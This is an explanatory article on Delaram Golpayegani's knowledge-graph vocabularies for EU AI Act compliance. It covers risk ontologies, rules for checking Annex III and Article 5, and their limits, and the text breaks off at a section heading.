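# Delaram Golpayegani's case for knowledge graphs in EU AI Act compliance, and its limits

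## What compliance problem does Golpayegani want knowledge graphs to solve?

The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its duties are stricter for systems that pose a greater risk to health, safety and fundamental rights. It bans some practices and allows high-risk AI systems only if they meet extra requirements. Companies show compliance largely through written information about the system, its use, its risks and the measures against those risks. Delaram Golpayegani, a computer scientist in Dublin, wants companies and authorities to store this information as a knowledge graph, a set of linked statements that software can query and combine.

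Golpayegani is a research fellow at the ADAPT Centre in Trinity College Dublin, where she completed her doctorate in 2025. Her Trinity profile, *Dr. Delaram Golpayegani*, also lists work on European and international AI standards. Golpayegani (2025) discloses in a footnote to her doctoral thesis, *Semantic Frameworks to Support the EU AI Act's Risk Management and Documentation*, that she has belonged to JTC 21 since 2021 through Ireland's national standards body. JTC 21 is the joint committee in which the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC are writing the Act's technical standards, so she comments on those standards as both a participant and a researcher.

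### The duties she concentrates on

The provider, which places a system on the market or puts it into service under its own name, has most of the duties. The deployer, which uses the system under its own authority, has fewer. These duties depend largely on the system's intended purpose, meaning the use the provider intends for it, including the context and conditions of that use.

A firm that sells a program for ranking job applicants must first classify it under the AI Act. Article 5 lists prohibited practices. Under Article 6, a system is high-risk if it belongs to a product covered by one of the EU product laws in Annex I, or if its use appears in Annex III, which includes recruitment. Under Article 6(3), a provider may conclude that a system in an Annex III area poses no significant risk of harm and so is not high-risk, but it must document that assessment and still register the system.

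If the program is high-risk, Article 9 requires the firm to run a risk management system, a "continuous iterative process", for as long as the program lasts. Article 11 requires the firm to write technical documentation before the program reaches the market and keep it up to date afterwards. Annex IV sets the minimum contents. Golpayegani's breakdown of that annex is about a dozen pages long and includes the development process, monitoring and control, risk management, a log of changes and the plan for monitoring after sale. The firm must keep the documentation available to national authorities for ten years, according to the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Article 49 also requires Annex III systems to be registered in an EU database, which Article 71 governs.

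Golpayegani acknowledges that the Act's other requirements matter just as much, but she focuses on these because authorities and assessment bodies use a system's technical documentation to judge whether it conforms.

### What applies in December 2026

Few of these duties apply yet. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, delayed the Act's high-risk rules for Annex III uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The Act's high-risk rules for Annex I products now apply from 2 August 2028. The amending law was published on 24 July 2026 and entered into force on 27 July, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The original prohibitions in Article 5 have applied since February 2025. Two new ones, on non-consensual intimate material and child sexual abuse material, took effect on 2 December 2026.

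The Omnibus did not amend Articles 9, 49 or 71. It postponed the classification rules and Article 16, which obliges providers to register high-risk systems, but not Article 49, which is in a later section of the same chapter. Registration will therefore have little practical effect before December 2027. The changes to the paperwork are modest. Small mid-cap companies, the size class just above small and medium-sized enterprises, may now use the simplified documentation form previously reserved for smaller firms, and assessment bodies must accept it. Providers who rely on the Article 6(3) exception have two fewer items to enter in the database.

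One reason for the delay is that the technical standards are late, which bears directly on Golpayegani's argument. The Act states only essential requirements and leaves the technical detail to harmonised standards, which CEN and CENELEC write at the Commission's request. A provider that follows a harmonised standard gains a presumption of conformity. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, records that the two organisations missed their original deadline of April 2025 and the extended deadline of August 2025. The first harmonised standard appeared in October 2026. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) identifies it as EN 18286:2026, on quality management. The others, including one on risk management, are still being developed. On 27 November, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency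 around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) also complained that the process was not open enough.

Golpayegani worked in this gap, using ISO and IEC standards that she considered strong candidates for harmonisation, though she acknowledged that other researchers had found them insufficient for the Act. For the quality-management duty, her candidate was ISO/IEC 42001 on AI management systems, but the European standard for that duty, EN 18286, is a different document. This is only one case, and quality management is not her main subject, but a vocabulary based on expected standards will need revising once the actual standards are published.

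### Knowledge graphs, ontologies and taxonomies

Call the invented hiring program SortCV. Its provider might record three statements:

- SortCV → has purpose → ranking job applicants
- SortCV → has risk → unfair rejection of older applicants
- monthly bias test → reduces → unfair rejection of older applicants

Each statement has the form "thing, relation, thing", and together they make a small knowledge graph. Because two of them share a term, software can join them to check whether SortCV has any risk with no measure against it, which can't be determined from either statement alone. If a supplier or a customer publishes more statements about SortCV using the same names, those statements can go into the same graph without anyone redesigning a form.

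An ontology formally defines the kinds of things and relations that may appear in such a graph. Here it would specify that "has risk" connects an AI system to a risk and "reduces" connects a measure to a risk. A taxonomy arranges categories from general to specific. For example, a taxonomy might place unfair rejection of older applicants under age discrimination, and age discrimination under discrimination. A search for discrimination risks would then find SortCV, even though its provider never entered the word "discrimination".

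Data have machine-readable semantics when their terms and relations have published definitions that software can apply. Software can open a spreadsheet with a column headed "risk", but without such definitions it can't determine whether the column lists causes, events or injuries.

Golpayegani uses Semantic Web technologies, a set of languages from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), the body that sets web standards. They include RDF for writing the statements, OWL for defining ontologies, SPARQL for queries and SHACL for checking a graph against rules. Her two vocabularies, the AI Risk Ontology (AIRO) and the Vocabulary of AI Risks (VAIR), use them to describe AI systems and their risks.

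### The argument

The fullest statement of the case is the opening chapter of the thesis. Golpayegani restates it with Harshvardhan Pandit, Declan O'Sullivan and Dave Lewis in a paper of October 2026, Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues' *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026). Laid out as premises and a conclusion, it runs roughly like this:

1. Complying with the Act means keeping, querying and sharing a great deal of information.
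2. That information changes often and comes from many parties.
3. The Act and the technical standards use terms differently.
4. The Act itself requires a machine-readable database.
5. W3C technologies have served similar purposes under other EU digital laws, notably the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).
6. So shared, open definitions should reduce the work of compliance and make providers' claims easier to check.

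The articles and annexes already described determine how much information is required, but they can't establish how much work it causes. In the Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council of the European Union concede that the burden has been "heavier than expected", but they blame late standards and late national authorities. They offer more time, simpler forms and fewer fields. Golpayegani proposes better-structured information, which is compatible with those remedies but rests on a different view of what causes the burden.

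Her point about change is easy to verify. She worked through seven versions of the Act published between April 2021 and July 2024, and the Omnibus has since amended it again. Among other things, the Omnibus rewrote the definition of "safety component", on which much of the Annex I route depends. Software that serves only convenience or efficiency no longer counts, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. The Commission can also amend the list of high-risk uses without a new law. Changes to an AI system can have legal effect too. A system already on the market when the high-risk rules begin to apply generally comes under them only after a significant change in its design, so its provider will want a reliable record of what changed and when.

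The amended Article 25 requires a provider and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. If another company takes over the provider's role, for instance by repurposing the system for a high-risk use, the original provider must usually pass on documentation. These firms therefore have to exchange information, even though they may describe the same component differently.

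The word "risk" is the best example of the terminology problem. The Act defines it as the combination of the probability of harm and the severity of that harm. ISO 31000, the general risk management standard on which the AI standard ISO/IEC 23894 relies, defines it as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", which may be good or bad. ISO/IEC 23894 also deals mainly with risks to the organisation, whereas the Act protects people. A company could therefore keep an exemplary risk register under the standard that says little about the people its system affects, such as job applicants. An ontology can separate the two meanings and link them, but it cannot decide whether a particular entry in the register satisfies Article 9 of the Act.

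Article 71(4) does require the database to be machine-readable, but it covers only registration data, a small part of what a provider must keep. "Machine-readable" also need not mean a knowledge graph, and a well-designed table might be enough. Golpayegani and her co-authors use the term more strictly, and do not apply it to a risk taxonomy that MIT researchers published as a spreadsheet. In her thesis she says only that the Act "gives hints" about the kind of tool it needs, which seems right. The Omnibus has since added a stronger hint. Under the new Article 77(1), bodies that protect fundamental rights can, where their work requires it, obtain documentation in a "machine-readable format" from market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that police products on sale. This applies to much more than the database, but it doesn't specify which machine-readable format to use either.

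Golpayegani cites earlier Semantic Web tools for the GDPR and the EU's Data Governance Act, and considers the technology proven for compliance work. These tools are good evidence that researchers can express legal duties in Semantic Web languages, but they don't establish whether AI providers will adopt the result and save effort by using it.

Even if every premise were beyond dispute, the conclusion would still be a prediction. In the thesis, Golpayegani treats it as one by asking "to what extent" Semantic Web technologies can facilitate compliance. In the 2026 paper, Golpayegani and colleagues make the stronger claim that these technologies ensure machine-readability "and in turn interoperability". The format does provide machine-readability, but interoperability also requires separate organisations to choose the same terms and apply them in the same way, which a format cannot ensure.

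### Three benefits that can be tested

The case for knowledge graphs rests on three benefits, interoperability, automated checking and auditability. These are more specific than "less work" and "easier to check", which are too vague to test against evidence.

Interoperability means that separate organisations can exchange and combine descriptions of AI systems without retyping or reinterpreting them. Testing this fairly requires organisations that built their tools independently. For example, SortCV's supplier might export a description of a component, and both the provider's software and later an authority's software would have to read it correctly.

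In automated checking, software applies explicit rules to a description and reports the result, such as a match with a use in Annex III or a missing piece of required information. Besides running without errors, the software should produce results that agree with competent legal judgement, including on cases that the people who wrote the rules did not pick.

Auditability means that an outside assessor can trace a provider's claims from a risk to the measure against it and the evidence for that measure, and can see what has changed. Knowledge graphs would improve auditability if assessors found gaps and errors faster or more reliably with them than with ordinary documents. A traceable claim may still be false. For example, SortCV's provider could record a monthly bias test and link it to the right risk without ever running the test.

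### What she leaves out

Golpayegani models the information that risk management produces. She does not offer methods for reducing risk, such as statistical tests of a model's robustness or procedures for finding bias. She writes mainly for providers and treats the fundamental rights impact assessment that Article 27 requires of some deployers as a related but separate task.

The other large exclusion is general-purpose AI models, the kind behind ChatGPT and Gemini, on which developers build many different systems. Golpayegani leaves them out because the Act governs them through a process separate from its product-safety rules, with obligations that lawmakers added during the negotiations. She is familiar with the subject, having taken part in drafting the EU's code of practice for such models, according to the ADAPT Centre's profile *Dr. Delaram Golpayegani*. The 2026 paper keeps the same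 boundary. A hiring program built on a general-purpose model is still an AI system within her scope, but some of what its provider has to document will come from the model's developer, whose duties under the Act she does not model.

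## How do AIRO and VAIR describe AI risk, and how do they differ from other taxonomies?

AIRO is a formal model for describing one use of an AI system and its risks. Golpayegani published the first version with Pandit and Lewis in 2022, and the three added VAIR in 2023. AIRO contains general concepts such as "purpose" and "risk source", and VAIR contains specific terms for those concepts, such as detecting prohibited behaviour during a test.

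### A use and its risks

Half of AIRO describes how someone uses a system: the domain, the purpose, the capability that serves that purpose (such as facial recognition), the place of use and the people involved. It separates roles that everyday language doesn't distinguish. If a university monitors online exams with AI, the university is the deployer, the instructor who watches for alarms is the AI user, and the student is an AI subject, as is a flatmate who appears on camera. Domain, purpose, capability, deployer and subject make up the five-concept structure for testing a use against Annex III.

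The other half describes risks, and the relation "has risk" links the two halves. This relation can start from the whole system or from one component, so a provider can attach a risk to a face-analysis model it bought from a supplier.

Golpayegani and colleagues count 56 classes, or kinds of thing, and 61 relations between them. They took definitions from the Act where it had them and from international standards otherwise. Only five definitions come from the Act, and these cover AI systems, general-purpose models and the organisations responsible for them. Most of the risk terms, including risk source, consequence and likelihood, come from ISO 31073, a general vocabulary for risk management. The Act contains few such terms, so the researchers had little choice but to borrow them, and they then had to adapt a vocabulary written for organisations to a law about harm to people.

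### Three definitions of risk

The most important term to adapt was "risk", which the Act defines in terms of harm and ISO in terms of objectives. Golpayegani points out that neither definition is specific to AI, and she proposes a third. AIRO defines a risk as a "state of uncertainty associated with an AI system" that could cause harm, and describes it by its sources, consequences, impacts, likelihood and severity.

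If the exam monitor sometimes raises false alarms, an assessor using the Act's definition of risk asks how likely the alarms are to harm students, and how badly. An assessor using ISO's definition asks how the alarms affect the organisation's objectives, such as publishing results on time, and also counts good effects, such as a larger saving on invigilators than expected. AIRO counts only harm, as the Act does, because Golpayegani found nothing in the Act that weighs risks against benefits. Like ISO, it also traces where a risk comes from.

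AIRO also treats a risk as an item in a knowledge graph, linked to other items, whereas the Act's definition makes it close to a quantity, which can be high or low. According to the ontology's online documentation, *AIRO (AI Risk Ontology)*, severity belongs to a consequence or an impact rather than to the risk. A provider can therefore record that the same fault is a nuisance for the university but serious for the student. However, AIRO has no rule for combining likelihood and severity into an overall level, so two providers could enter the same facts and still disagree about whether the risk is acceptable.

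### Tracing a risk through Proctify

Golpayegani's main example is Proctify, an invented exam-monitoring system that she specified with researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. It uses webcam video to track the head position, gaze and facial landmarks of a student sitting an online exam. A model determines whether the behaviour is suspicious, for example because the student looks away or another person appears. If so, the system raises an alarm and an instructor decides what to do. Annex III lists this use, so Proctify is very likely high-risk.

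One of its risks is lower accuracy for students with darker skin. Golpayegani's description supplies that risk, the rights at stake and the measures against it. The source and the consequence below are plausible additions that complete the chain:

- too few darker-skinned faces in the training data → is risk source for → lower accuracy for students with darker skin
- lower accuracy for students with darker skin → has consequence → false alarms during exams
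- false alarms during exams → has impact → unfair treatment of these students
- unfair treatment of these students → has impact on area → right to non-discrimination
- more representative training data → modifies → too few darker-skinned faces in the training data

The last statement describes a risk control. ISO defines a control as something that maintains or modifies a risk. In AIRO, a control can act anywhere along the chain. More representative data addresses the risk source, and frequent accuracy tests can reveal the risk. A clear protocol for handling alarms can limit the impact by requiring the instructor to review the video before accusing anyone.

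The graph also has to record which control addresses which risk. In Golpayegani's short listing, one statement lists the darker-skin risk for Proctify and another lists bias testing as a control, but neither connects the test to the risk. A human reader will guess the connection, whereas software needs a further statement.

AIRO separates consequence from impact to correct for the organisational focus of the ISO standards, which Soler Garrido and other researchers at the Joint Research Centre criticised in 2023. In AIRO, a consequence is the direct outcome of a risk and may stay inside the organisation, as when an alarm interrupts an exam and staff spend the afternoon reviewing video. An impact is the resulting effect on individuals, groups, society or the environment, such as a student losing marks or facing a disciplinary hearing. Because AIRO records impacts separately, readers can see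 when a provider has recorded none.

AIRO's code separates impacts from consequences less strictly than its definitions do. The documentation makes impact a subclass of consequence, so software that applies this rule will return both when someone searches for consequences. Searching for impacts, which is more useful under the Act, still returns only impacts. But AIRO doesn't prevent a provider from recording a student's lost marks only as a consequence.

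### Why VAIR is separate

At first AIRO contained the specific terms too, but it became harder to manage and reuse as it grew. Its developers also noticed that new drafts of the Act and new standards added specific terms but barely changed the general concepts. They moved the specific terms into VAIR, which can change without affecting the core. A small core also makes it easier to write a list of terms for one sector. In 2022, Golpayegani and four colleagues, including a legal researcher and two ethicists, built the Health AI Risk Taxonomy on AIRO using real incidents from healthcare.

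VAIR has 402 classes. Purposes are by far the largest group, with 118. Only 80 classes are risk terms: 44 risk sources, 20 controls, 7 areas of impact, 5 impacts and 4 consequences. Some of the purposes come from drafts of Annex III and are not in the final Act, so a purpose listed in VAIR is not necessarily one the Act treats as high-risk.

Five impacts is very few for a vocabulary of AI risks. Golpayegani explains that her sources contain little about specific AI risks and that such risks depend heavily on context. AIRO's design is also a reason, because a provider states whom an impact affects and which area it touches, such as the right to non-discrimination, rather than picking "racial discrimination in exams" from a list. This keeps the vocabulary short and flexible, but it does little to help a team think of harms it has missed, which is much of the purpose of a long list. Golpayegani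 checked that VAIR was complete only for describing the uses in Annex III, so using it as a checklist of harms would be a mistake.

### Integration into the Data Privacy Vocabulary

Concepts from AIRO and VAIR are now also part of the Data Privacy Vocabulary (DPV), a larger vocabulary from a W3C community group. The group started in 2019 and worked mainly on describing the use of personal data under the GDPR. AIRO had already borrowed some terms from DPV, and its developers asked the group to consider AI. After some deliberation, the group widened its scope, divided DPV into modules and accepted concepts from both vocabularies, the first time it had absorbed a major outside resource. It created new modules for AI and the AI Act and expanded its existing ones on technology and risk.

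A company selling an exam-monitoring system must comply with the GDPR as well as the AI Act, so a single vocabulary for both would be convenient. Golpayegani and colleagues also count the W3C community group's review as an assessment of their work. The review is some evidence of quality, but Pandit and Golpayegani helped write DPV's second version, and a community group's output is not a formal W3C standard. AIRO and VAIR remain available separately, which is simpler for anyone who needs only AI risks but leaves similar concepts to maintain in two places.

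### How the other schemes differ

AIRO starts from a use of AI, whereas many other schemes start from things that have gone wrong. Golpayegani helped to write the taxonomy of harms for the AIAAIC repository, a public collection of more than 2,200 AI incidents and controversies from the media. It has 9 broad types of harm and 69 narrower ones. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, distinguishes tangible from intangible harm, and harm that has happened from harm that reasonably could happen. Annotators use a version of its framework to label cases in the AI Incident Database. The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) sorts problems by type (security, ethics or performance) and by stage of development.

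The OECD's framework for classifying AI systems is closer to the first half of AIRO. The framework describes an AI system's use along five dimensions: people and planet, economic context, data and input, the model, and its task and output. It covers benefits as well as risks.

Other resources are lists of risks. The MIT AI Risk Repository collects 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks and sorts them both by cause and by domain of harm. IBM's AI Risk Atlas groups risks by whether they arise in training data, inference (running the model), output, non-technical matters or AI agents. The 2026 Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy, meant for audits, divides 10 main risks into 21 assessment areas and 70 narrower test scopes.

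Hernandez, Golpayegani and Lewis built TAIR, the Trustworthy AI Requirements Ontology, in 2024 to describe requirements rather than systems or risks. Its "satisfied by" relation lets a user record that a requirement in a standard such as ISO/IEC 42001 meets a requirement in the Act.

| Resource | Main purpose | Coverage of harms | Encoding | Link to the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIRO and VAIR | Describe a use and its risks | No list of harm types; impacts described by area and people affected | Ontology | Built on it |
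| OECD | Assess a use | Impacts and affected groups | Text | Not built on it |
| AIAAIC | Label incidents | 9 types, 69 subtypes | Spreadsheet | Not built on it |
| CSET | Label incidents | Tangible or intangible, actual or potential | Informal schema | Not built on it |
| AVID | Catalogue vulnerabilities | Security, ethics, performance | JSON schema | Not built on it |
| MIT | Collect known risks | 1,725 risks | Spreadsheet | Not built on it |
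| IBM AI Risk Atlas | Sort risks by origin | Five groups | Machine-readable | Not built on it |
| Eticas | Support audits | 10 risks, 21 areas, 70 test scopes | Machine-readable | Mapped to it |
| TAIR | Map requirements | None | Ontology | Maps it to standards |

MIT's spreadsheet has no formally defined relations between its entries, so a program can't infer from it that one risk is the source of another. AVID's JSON schema is more structured because it specifies which fields a record has, but it doesn't define how the concepts in those fields relate. Even the Artificial Intelligence Ontology of 2024 only arranges its 444 concepts in a hierarchy, with no other relations between them.

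A spreadsheet is enough for many purposes. A team trying to think of everything that could go wrong with Proctify would get more from MIT's 1,725 entries than from VAIR's five impacts. AIRO is more useful once the team has identified the risks and wants to find, for example, impacts that have no control.

Golpayegani compares AIRO and VAIR with six of the older schemes on nine criteria she chose. They meet all but one, explicit types of harm. No other scheme in the comparison meets the criteria of alignment with the Act or alignment with standards. Most of those schemes were made to catalogue incidents or news, not to help with legal compliance. Each criterion is also marked only as present or absent, so a scheme with 69 kinds of harm scores no better than one with three. The comparison is therefore a poor guide to which scheme is best, though it gives a fair picture of what each contains.

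### Are they still the only ones?

In the thesis, which surveyed the field in 2024, Golpayegani called AIRO and VAIR the only ontologies aligned with the Act's requirements. The claim was debatable even then, since TAIR already mapped some of those requirements to a standard, and as worded it no longer holds. Golpayegani and colleagues now cite an ontology by Sabaliauskaite and colleagues that draws on the Act and NATO frameworks to cover AI with both civil and military uses, and one by Rintamaki and Pandit for fundamental rights impact assessments. DPV also has a module for the Act.

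Their claim in 2026 is narrower: no other ontology provides a "holistic" model of AI risks. This is more plausible, because the newer ontologies deal with a particular kind of system or duty, and Rintamaki and Pandit's ontology reuses AIRO through DPV. Still, the claim that no other holistic model exists rests on a review that they did not intend to be exhaustive.

### Combining a formal model with long lists

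A provider can combine AIRO's formal structure with longer lists of risks, which add detail that VAIR lacks. IBM researchers did this in Risk Atlas Nexus, a system for managing AI risks. They used AIRO as the base vocabulary and mapped several risk lists, including their own atlas, to one another. They also used AIRO in Usage Governance Advisor, a tool that suggests relevant risks and measures for an intended use.

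A mapping records how an entry in one list relates to an entry in another. SKOS, the W3C taxonomy standard that VAIR uses, has relations for exact matches, close matches, broader or narrower terms, and related terms. If two lists use different names for leaks of personal data, an exact match lets software treat the entries as one, so a search for either finds both.

Published definitions can also resolve some cases where one term has two meanings. In Golpayegani's earlier papers, "AI user" meant the organisation that the final Act calls the deployer. In AIRO it now means a person or group that interacts with the system. An old record that names a university as the AI user of Proctify should therefore map to "AI deployer", not AIRO's current "AI user".

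"Bias" is harder to match because one list might use the word for skewed training data and another for unfair treatment of people. In Proctify, these are at opposite ends of the chain. Recording them as an exact match would be wrong, and software relying on that match might report the unfair treatment as solved because the provider had collected more data. Marking the two entries as related avoids that error but doesn't show how they relate. With AIRO, a modeller can record the skewed data as a risk source and the unfair treatment as an impact, then join them through the risk and its consequence.

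Someone still has to read both definitions and choose the relation. Two careful people may choose differently, especially when a list offers only a label and a short description. Software can't reliably fill the gaps by following chains of close matches, because under SKOS, two terms that are each close to a third aren't necessarily close to each other. Even a mapping that everyone accepts only relates the terms. The provider still has to investigate whether Proctify's training data is skewed and whether that leads to unfair treatment of students.

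## What can software check, and what still needs human judgement?

Once a provider has described a system using terms from AIRO and VAIR, software can compare that description with rules based on the Act. Golpayegani's main example is checking whether the system is high-risk under Annex III, which every provider must determine early on.

### Five concepts for Annex III

Annex III lists 25 kinds of high-risk use in eight areas and describes each use in a sentence or two of legal prose. In *To Be High-Risk, or Not To Be*, Golpayegani, Pandit and Lewis (2023) looked for the smallest set of concepts needed to tell these uses apart and settled on five: domain, purpose, capability, deployer and AI subject. "Purpose" here means only the goal of using the system, so it is narrower than the Act's "intended purpose".

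Golpayegani repeated the exercise on five versions of the Act. Lawmakers changed the list considerably between versions, but the five concepts could still distinguish every use on it. This is decent evidence that the structure will still work after further amendments. She may have misread some entries, though, since she describes the first round of annotation as based on an "intuitive understanding" of the Act.

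### The rule for police profiling

Point 6(e) of Annex III covers profiling in criminal cases. In Golpayegani's version, a system is high-risk under this point if all five of these conditions hold:

- the domain is law enforcement
- the purpose is detecting, investigating or prosecuting criminal offences
- the capability is profiling
- the deployer is a law enforcement authority, someone acting for one, or an EU institution, body, office or agency
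- the AI subject is a natural person

Golpayegani wrote the rule in SHACL, where a rule describes what the data should look like and the software produces a detailed report only when the data break it. If she had written the five conditions directly, a high-risk system would have passed without a report, and every other system would have produced one. She therefore made the rule require that the five conditions not all be true. A system that meets all five breaks the rule, and the report includes point 6(e) as the reason.

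The table shows how the rule applies to two systems. The burglary profiler is invented, and the other is an example Golpayegani and colleagues used when presenting the 2023 paper.

| Concept | Burglary profiler | Example from 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | Law enforcement: met | Law enforcement: met |
| Purpose | Investigating criminal offences: met | Assessing past criminal behaviour: not met |
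| Capability | Profiling: met | Behaviour analysis: not met |
| Deployer | Police force: met | Law enforcement authority: met |
| AI subject | Burglary suspects: met | People suspected of a crime: met |
| Result | Reported as high-risk | No report |

In 2023, Golpayegani and colleagues gave the second system as an example of a high-risk use under point 6(e) of the Council's November 2022 draft. In the final Act, assessing past criminal behaviour comes under point 6(d), so the system is probably still high-risk, but under a different rule. A provider therefore can't conclude much from a single rule that doesn't match.

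Golpayegani coded the rules for both the Council's draft and the final Act, and software can check the same system description against either set. If the Commission proposed classifying a new use as high-risk, an authority could check existing descriptions against the proposed rule to see which systems it would affect.

### Missing and multiple values

The rule, as printed in the thesis, works when a description has exactly one value for each concept, but gives wrong answers in two other situations. Golpayegani doesn't discuss these errors, but they follow from how the W3C specification defines SHACL.

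In SHACL, a condition on a relation such as "has capability" applies only to the values the software finds there, so the condition holds if there are none. To require a value, a rule must also set a minimum count. Golpayegani does this elsewhere in the thesis, in an example that requires every system to have a provider, but the printed rule for point 6(e) sets no minimum. If a police force described a tool that transcribes interviews for criminal investigations but left the capability blank, software applying this rule would report the tool as high-risk profiling, and it would do the same for a system with no description at all.

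The opposite error occurs when a concept has several values, because every value must meet the condition. If the police use a single system both to profile burglary suspects and to plan patrol rosters, for example, the purpose condition fails because planning rosters is not a listed purpose, and the software reports nothing. The rule should require only that at least one purpose is on the list.

This second error is more serious because an extra purpose can hide a high-risk system, while a blank field leads to a false alarm that someone will probably notice. A provider that wrongly treats a high-risk system as not high-risk can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover.

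Both errors are easy to fix, since SHACL can require at least one value of a given kind. Careful users can avoid them in the meantime. The online tool based on the rules asks for a value for each concept, and AIRO is meant to describe one use at a time, so a provider can describe the profiling and the rosters separately. But Golpayegani tested each rule on only two synthetic descriptions, one that should match and one that shouldn't, and such a small test can easily miss errors like these.

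SHACL software can use VAIR's hierarchy only if the hierarchy is in the data it checks. If the AI subject in a description is a "suspect", the data must also include the fact that suspects are natural persons, or the condition will fail.

### What the Annex III rules leave out

The rules don't cover the Article 6(3) exceptions for systems that pose no significant risk of harm. A system can qualify only if it does one of four things:

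- performs a narrow procedural task
- improves the result of a human activity that is already complete
- detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them
- prepares for an assessment that matters to an Annex III use

The exception never applies to a system that profiles people, so it doesn't affect point 6(e). It matters a great deal in recruitment, where a tool that only spots duplicate applications would probably qualify. Golpayegani describes the four tasks but doesn't turn them into rules, which would be hard because whether a task is "narrow" is a matter of degree.

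*AIRO (AI Risk Ontology)*, the ontology's online documentation, still describes this exception in the words of an earlier draft of the Act, in which it applied only if a system's output was "purely accessory" to a decision. People still have to update a published vocabulary, even if the changes may be easy to make.

Annex I is a larger gap. Golpayegani tried the five concepts on two of its product laws, those on toys and medical devices, and found they weren't enough. For toys she had to add "modality", meaning whether the AI system is the product itself or a safety component of it. Even then, the provider would need to know whether the toy requires third-party assessment. She calls the result for Annex I "inconclusive" and did not analyse the other product laws, because that takes specialist knowledge she says she lacks.

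These gaps limit what users can learn from *Is My AI System High-Risk?*, ADAPT Centre's free online tool. The user chooses values for the five concepts from lists, and the tool returns "high-risk" or "not high-risk" with a report. "Not high-risk" means only that no Annex III rule matched. According to the tool's disclaimer, the result is guidance rather than legal advice, and users should check for prohibited practices before they start.

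### Prohibited practices

*Semantic Patterns of Prohibited AI Systems in the EU AI Act* (Golpayegani, Pandit and Lewis, 2025) applied the same method to the eight practices that Article 5 then prohibited. The deployer was not decisive for any of them. The researchers kept the other four concepts and added the data processed, the place of use and a group of concepts for harm: the consequence, its impact, the severity of that impact and who suffers it.

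Their worked example is Article 5(1)(a), which bans subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's behaviour and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. They describe a chatbot that impersonates someone's friend in order to obtain money:

- chatbot → has capability → impersonation (a deceptive technique)
- chatbot → has AI subject → chatbot user (a natural person)
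- chatbot → has risk → fraud
- fraud → has consequence → victim tricked into transferring money (impaired decision-making)
- victim tricked into transferring money → has impact → financial loss (a harm)

Two more statements record that the loss has "extremely high severity" and that the user suffers it. The description then meets every condition, so the software reports the chatbot as prohibited.

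The method handles vague legal terms through the labels in brackets. Whoever wrote the description has already decided that impersonation is deceptive, so the software doesn't have to work that out. The rule also contains legal choices. The Act covers techniques with either the objective or the effect of distorting behaviour, but the rule checks only for the effect, which is reasonable because providers rarely admit to such an objective. The rule also replaces "significant harm" with "extremely high severity", so a harm recorded at any lower level doesn't match. A lawyer might well reject that threshold. In the thesis, Golpayegani had left severity out of the analysis because no thresholds for significant harm existed.

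Golpayegani and colleagues also wrote the rule in N3, a language for if-then rules, because the SHACL version was complicated and hard to read. As printed, the two versions can give different results. If a provider records a deceptive technique and a human subject but no risks, the SHACL rule treats the missing risk as meeting a condition and reports a prohibited practice. The N3 rule applies only when every link in the chain is recorded, so it reports nothing. The N3 version is closer to the law here, although an authority would still want to know why the provider had recorded no risks.

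The researchers checked these readings of Article 5 among themselves and say that lawyers and policymakers still need to review them. They have not yet coded the exceptions to the bans. For example, the Act allows emotion recognition at work for medical or safety reasons, but their pattern for that ban leaves this exception out. The Omnibus has since added two prohibitions that the 2025 rules don't cover, although the researchers had thought Article 5 was unlikely to change often.

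### What an auditor can ask

An auditor usually already has a description and wants to know what is missing from it. SPARQL queries are well suited to this. One of Golpayegani's queries checks whether any logging measure addresses harm to the right to non-discrimination. It searches for a chain of links from a system to a risk, from the risk to a consequence, and from the consequence to an impact on that right, then for a logging measure linked to the risk, the consequence or the impact. It returns yes or no.

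The provider of Proctify, the invented exam monitor, might log every alarm together with the instructor's response, and link the log to the unfair treatment of darker-skinned students. The query would then return yes. With ordinary documents, the auditor would have to find the passages on logging and on discrimination and decide whether they concerned the same problem, which would become tedious with fifty systems to check instead of one.

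A "yes" shows that the provider has recorded a measure, but the measure may not work. The log could omit half the alarms, or nobody might ever read it. One measure for one harm is also enough for a "yes", even if the provider lists five other discriminatory impacts with no controls. If the graph describes several systems, a match in any of them produces a "yes". The query also misses controls attached to a risk source, which AIRO allows. An auditor would learn more from a SPARQL query that names the system and returns every impact with no control anywhere along its chain.

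Golpayegani acknowledges that AIRO and VAIR cover only part of the Act's technical documentation and don't model the activities carried out over a system's life. Some duties require evidence of both a plan and its execution, which these vocabularies alone can't supply.

Queries can also draw on several sources. Golpayegani wrote a short demonstration script that finds the model inside a system, fetches its documentation from Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and extracts the licence. An auditor tracing a component back to its supplier would need to do the same on a larger scale.

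### Use policies and catalogues

AIUP, the AI Use Policy profile, is one of two further vocabularies Golpayegani built on AIRO. It extends a W3C language for permissions and obligations. A provider can record intended uses as permissions, ruled-out uses as prohibitions and conditions of use as duties. In her example, the provider of Proctify allows deployers to use it on students to detect prohibited behaviour during tests, as long as they train staff not to rely on it too heavily. A buyer could state its needs in the same form and use software to compare them with the provider's policy. It is still up to the deployer to carry out the training.

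AICat is for catalogues of AI systems, such as the EU database in which providers must register. It extends DCAT, a W3C vocabulary for data catalogues, and records details such as a system's provider, intended purpose, market status and the countries where it is available. It leaves out longer descriptive entries, such as the system's logic and the findings of a fundamental rights impact assessment. Golpayegani expects the EU database to take a similar approach, but she also names an alternative, MLDCAT-AP. This is another extension of DCAT and already has the support of the Commission's data interoperability programme, though it would need to be extended to cover whole AI systems.

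### Choosing the terms is a legal judgement

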